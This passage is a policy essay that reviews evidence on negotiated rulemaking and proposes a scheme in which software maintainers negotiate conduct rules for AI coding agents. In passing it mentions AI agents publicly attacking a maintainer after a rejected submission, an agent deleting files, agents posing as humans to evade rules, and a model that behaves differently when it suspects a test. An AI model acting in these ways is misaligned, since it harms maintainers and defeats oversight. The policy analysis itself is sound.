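Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked these claims against the 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996, which were fewer than one in a thousand of all their final rules. Twelve came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where a comparison was possible:

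| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days for substantial rules |
| Average time, if three unfinished rules had ended in December 1996 | 1,129 days | 1,108 days for substantial rules |
| Share that somebody challenged in court | 6 of 12 | 26% of all rules, 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

An earlier study had found that negotiation saved 11 months, but it covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick.

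Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, six or more challenges would happen about one time in five. But a government report claimed that negotiation cut the rate to 20%, and at that rate six or more would happen only about one time in fifty. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against the supporters' promise.

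Groups without a seat filed some of the lawsuits. The committee on cleaner petrol included the car, oil and renewable fuel industries and environmentalists, but nobody from the tanker-lorry companies, which the final rule made liable for the fuel they carried. Their association sued, and the EPA agreed to revise the rule. Participants also sued, sometimes because they thought the agency had departed from the agreement. Coglianese argues that negotiation creates new things to fight about, including who gets a seat and what the agreement meant.

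Negotiating a rule also takes a lot of time. David Doniger, a lawyer at the environmental group NRDC, spent 30 full days negotiating one on wood stoves, and estimated that written comments would have taken three.

Harter objected to how Coglianese had measured time and counted lawsuits, and argued that negotiated rules were better anyway. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that these criticisms did not undermine his findings and that Harter had no credible evidence of better rules. One of Harter's examples has some force. Congress changed the law while the EPA was working on one of the twelve rules, which delayed that rule, though Congress can delay ordinary rules too.

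A more persuasive defence of negotiated rulemaking is that speed and lawsuits are the wrong measures. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that people who negotiated EPA rules learned more, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied than people who took part in ordinary rulemaking. This is useful evidence about the negotiators, but it can't show what everyone else thought of the rules.

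Open comment did not give small groups equal influence either. Participants in both procedures saw the EPA and big business as the most influential parties. Negotiation placed a disproportionate burden on smaller groups, although Freeman and Langbein found no sign that this gave richer groups more influence than they had in ordinary rulemaking. However, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002) found that agencies appeared more responsive when they negotiated, but that the outcomes may have been more unequal.

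A scheme for AI agents should therefore pay poorer participants for their time and give people without a seat a chance to object before a rule takes effect. It shouldn't require everyone's consent. If a rule took 1,013 days, the EPA's average, a developer that released a model every five months would release six more before the first rule was ready.

### One scheme from start to finish: agents and software maintainers

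Suppose a law gives the maintainers of free software a say over AI agents that submit changes to their projects. A law is needed because the agents' developers gain too little from maintainers' goodwill to make concessions voluntarily. Now suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent.

GitHub and similar sites record who can accept changes to a project. Anyone who has accepted at least ten changes in the past year can register to vote for the panel, provided that other people's software depends on the project. Without that condition, somebody could set up a thousand fake projects and control the election.

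Voters elect six of the panel's twelve members and a lottery among the voters picks the other six, with no more than two from the same employer. The lottery makes it harder for a company to finance friendly candidates in advance, as Siemens did. The elected members can build experience, as works council members do. The comparison with a works council is weakest in the elections, because colleagues know the candidates and maintainers mostly won't.

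Developers pay into a fund in proportion to how many changes their agents submit, and an independent office pays the members at a published rate. If each of the twelve members spends 30 days on a negotiation, as Doniger did, at a hypothetical €400 a day, their time costs €144,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but twelve volunteers could not give up a combined 360 days of work without pay.

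**Trigger.** The right applies to any agent that can submit changes to projects its operator doesn't run, whatever the developer says the agent is for. This copies the German test of suitability. But almost any capable model can submit code with the right tools, so the developer would have to negotiate over nearly every release. A framework agreement can prevent this by limiting what reopens talks after the first negotiation. An update does so only if it changes how agents treat maintainers, for example by letting agents submit code without human approval. The panel has 14 days to object to other updates.

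**Information.** The developer gives the panel the agent's general instructions, default settings, test results and past complaints from maintainers. The panel can hire an expert at the fund's expense. Works councils often get too little information about AI, so the law should list what the developer must provide. Employees can watch software being used around them, but maintainers see only what an agent posts, so the panel also gets a working copy of the agent to try out.

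**Draft rule.** After trying it, the panel proposes four instructions for the agent:

1. Say in every submission that an agent made it, and give a contact who can stop the agent.
2. Keep to the project's limit on submissions, counted across all of the operator's accounts.
3. When a maintainer says stop, stop, and stay away until a maintainer lifts the ban.
4. Do not write publicly about a maintainer, or contact them elsewhere, because of a rejected submission.

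The developer has to put these where deployers and users can't override them. The third gives a stranger's message some authority over the agent, but the risk is small because a false order can at most end a contribution. The fourth would have protected Shambaugh while leaving the operator free to criticise a maintainer in person.

As with company agreements, technical limits are more reliable than instructions. GitHub can enforce the second and third rules by blocking accounts, but the fourth rule depends on training and inspection because nobody in the scheme controls every blog. Works councils rarely have this problem, because an employer usually controls the whole system in which a works agreement applies.

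**Deadline.** The two sides have 60 days to agree after the panel receives the complete file. If they don't, the case goes automatically to arbitration, which may take another 30 days. Until the case is resolved, the agent may submit changes only to projects that have opted in. This restriction puts some pressure on the developer to settle, while projects that want the agent's help can still get it. Harter's advice to make the consequences of failure clear supports setting the restriction in advance. Pattison and colleagues would probably object that it excludes every user's agent from a project that has done nothing. The workplace evidence includes no typical length for talks over software, so 60 days is a guess.

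The arbitration board is modelled on the German conciliation board, with three members from each side and a neutral chair. It must consider the software's users as well as the two sides, and choose the mildest restriction that solves the problem. If the maintainers want to ban all agents and the developer wants no limit, the board might allow each operator five submissions a month.

In Germany, a labour court appoints the chair if the two sides can't agree, and it has jurisdiction over the employer. A national court could do the same for developers that sell their agents in the country, but not for an anonymous operator abroad. GitHub could extend the ruling to everyone through its terms of service. But Microsoft owns GitHub, sells coding agents and sits on the foundation's board, so GitHub should have no part in choosing the chair.

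One proposal is for maintainers to test the agent before release by rejecting its submissions in copies of real projects, sometimes politely and sometimes rudely, and checking what it does next. The OECD's factory experiment supports trying a system out first.

If the agent follows the rules in all 300 trials, it probably breaks them less than 1% of the time, since an agent with a 1% violation rate would have about a 5% chance of doing this well. But with 100,000 rejections a year, even a 0.5% rate would mean 500 incidents. The agent may also behave worse outside the test, or treat a real project as a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did. The panel therefore needs checks after release. The factories could do without them because their software doesn't usually infer that it is being tested.

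**Review.** Every six months an independent auditor compares a sample of the agent's records with maintainers' complaints and publishes the result. The panel can demand an extra check at any time, as Deutsche Telekom's works council can. The old rules stay in force until the two sides agree on new ones, so the developer can't weaken them by letting them expire.

The auditor sees only records of submissions and of what the agent did after a rejection, because complete logs would also expose the operator's employees. An operator that uses its own copy of a model might keep no records. The auditor could then examine only the agent's public activity, much like the maintainers.

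### Objections to the scheme

Maintainers are unusually easy to count, but nobody could draw up an electoral roll of people whom agents might insult, impersonate or pester with phone calls. That is a good reason not to copy the panel everywhere, but not a reason to reject panels for groups that do have a roll. People who belong to no such group could have an individual right to identify the operator, get a reply and have the harm corrected. Even among maintainers, the registration rules will leave somebody out, as the EPA left out the tanker companies. Anyone can therefore object to the draft during the 60 days, and the panel has to answer in writing.

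Delay could also be dangerous. An agent might find a serious security flaw on the day it reaches a project's limit, or a developer might need to change an agent at once because it has started deleting people's files. The second problem is easier to handle, because a change that only restricts what the agent can do to others takes effect immediately and the panel reviews it afterwards.

For security flaws, projects could have a private channel outside the limit. But curl received many worthless reports while it was paying for them, so maintainers might miss an important report in an open channel. The agent would therefore have to include a short program that demonstrates the flaw, which GitHub could run before alerting a maintainer. Some real flaws are hard to demonstrate this way, and reports about them might wait longer than they do now.

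Developers will say that the file contains trade secrets, and they may be right about unreleased features, particularly if a panel member works for a competitor. But the panel doesn't need the model or its training data, just as the Las Vegas housekeepers didn't need their app's code. Members with a conflict of interest can leave the room, and an expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read the most sensitive test results for the others. This makes the panel more dependent on the expert, so the panel, not the developer, should choose who it is.

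Strict rules might drive developers to another country, or operators to another model. Rathbun's operator already switched between companies' models, and anyone can run a model published for download. Making the rules a condition of access helps more than pursuing each developer, since GitHub can require the same conduct from every agent account, whatever model it uses and wherever the developer is based. An agent that poses as a human can still evade these rules. The scheme would mainly bind companies that care about their reputation, and would do much less to restrain an operator determined to stay hidden.

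The scheme could also harm users. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people can now afford, and every limit on agents reduces that benefit a little. Someone who can't program might rely on an agent to fix a fault that stops them from working.

With free software, however, the user's agent can still fix the fault in the user's own copy, because the licence lets anyone change the code. The user loses only a quick review by the maintainer, which they were never entitled to. A shop's customer or a bank's client can't make their own copy of the service, so users would lose much more from a veto there.
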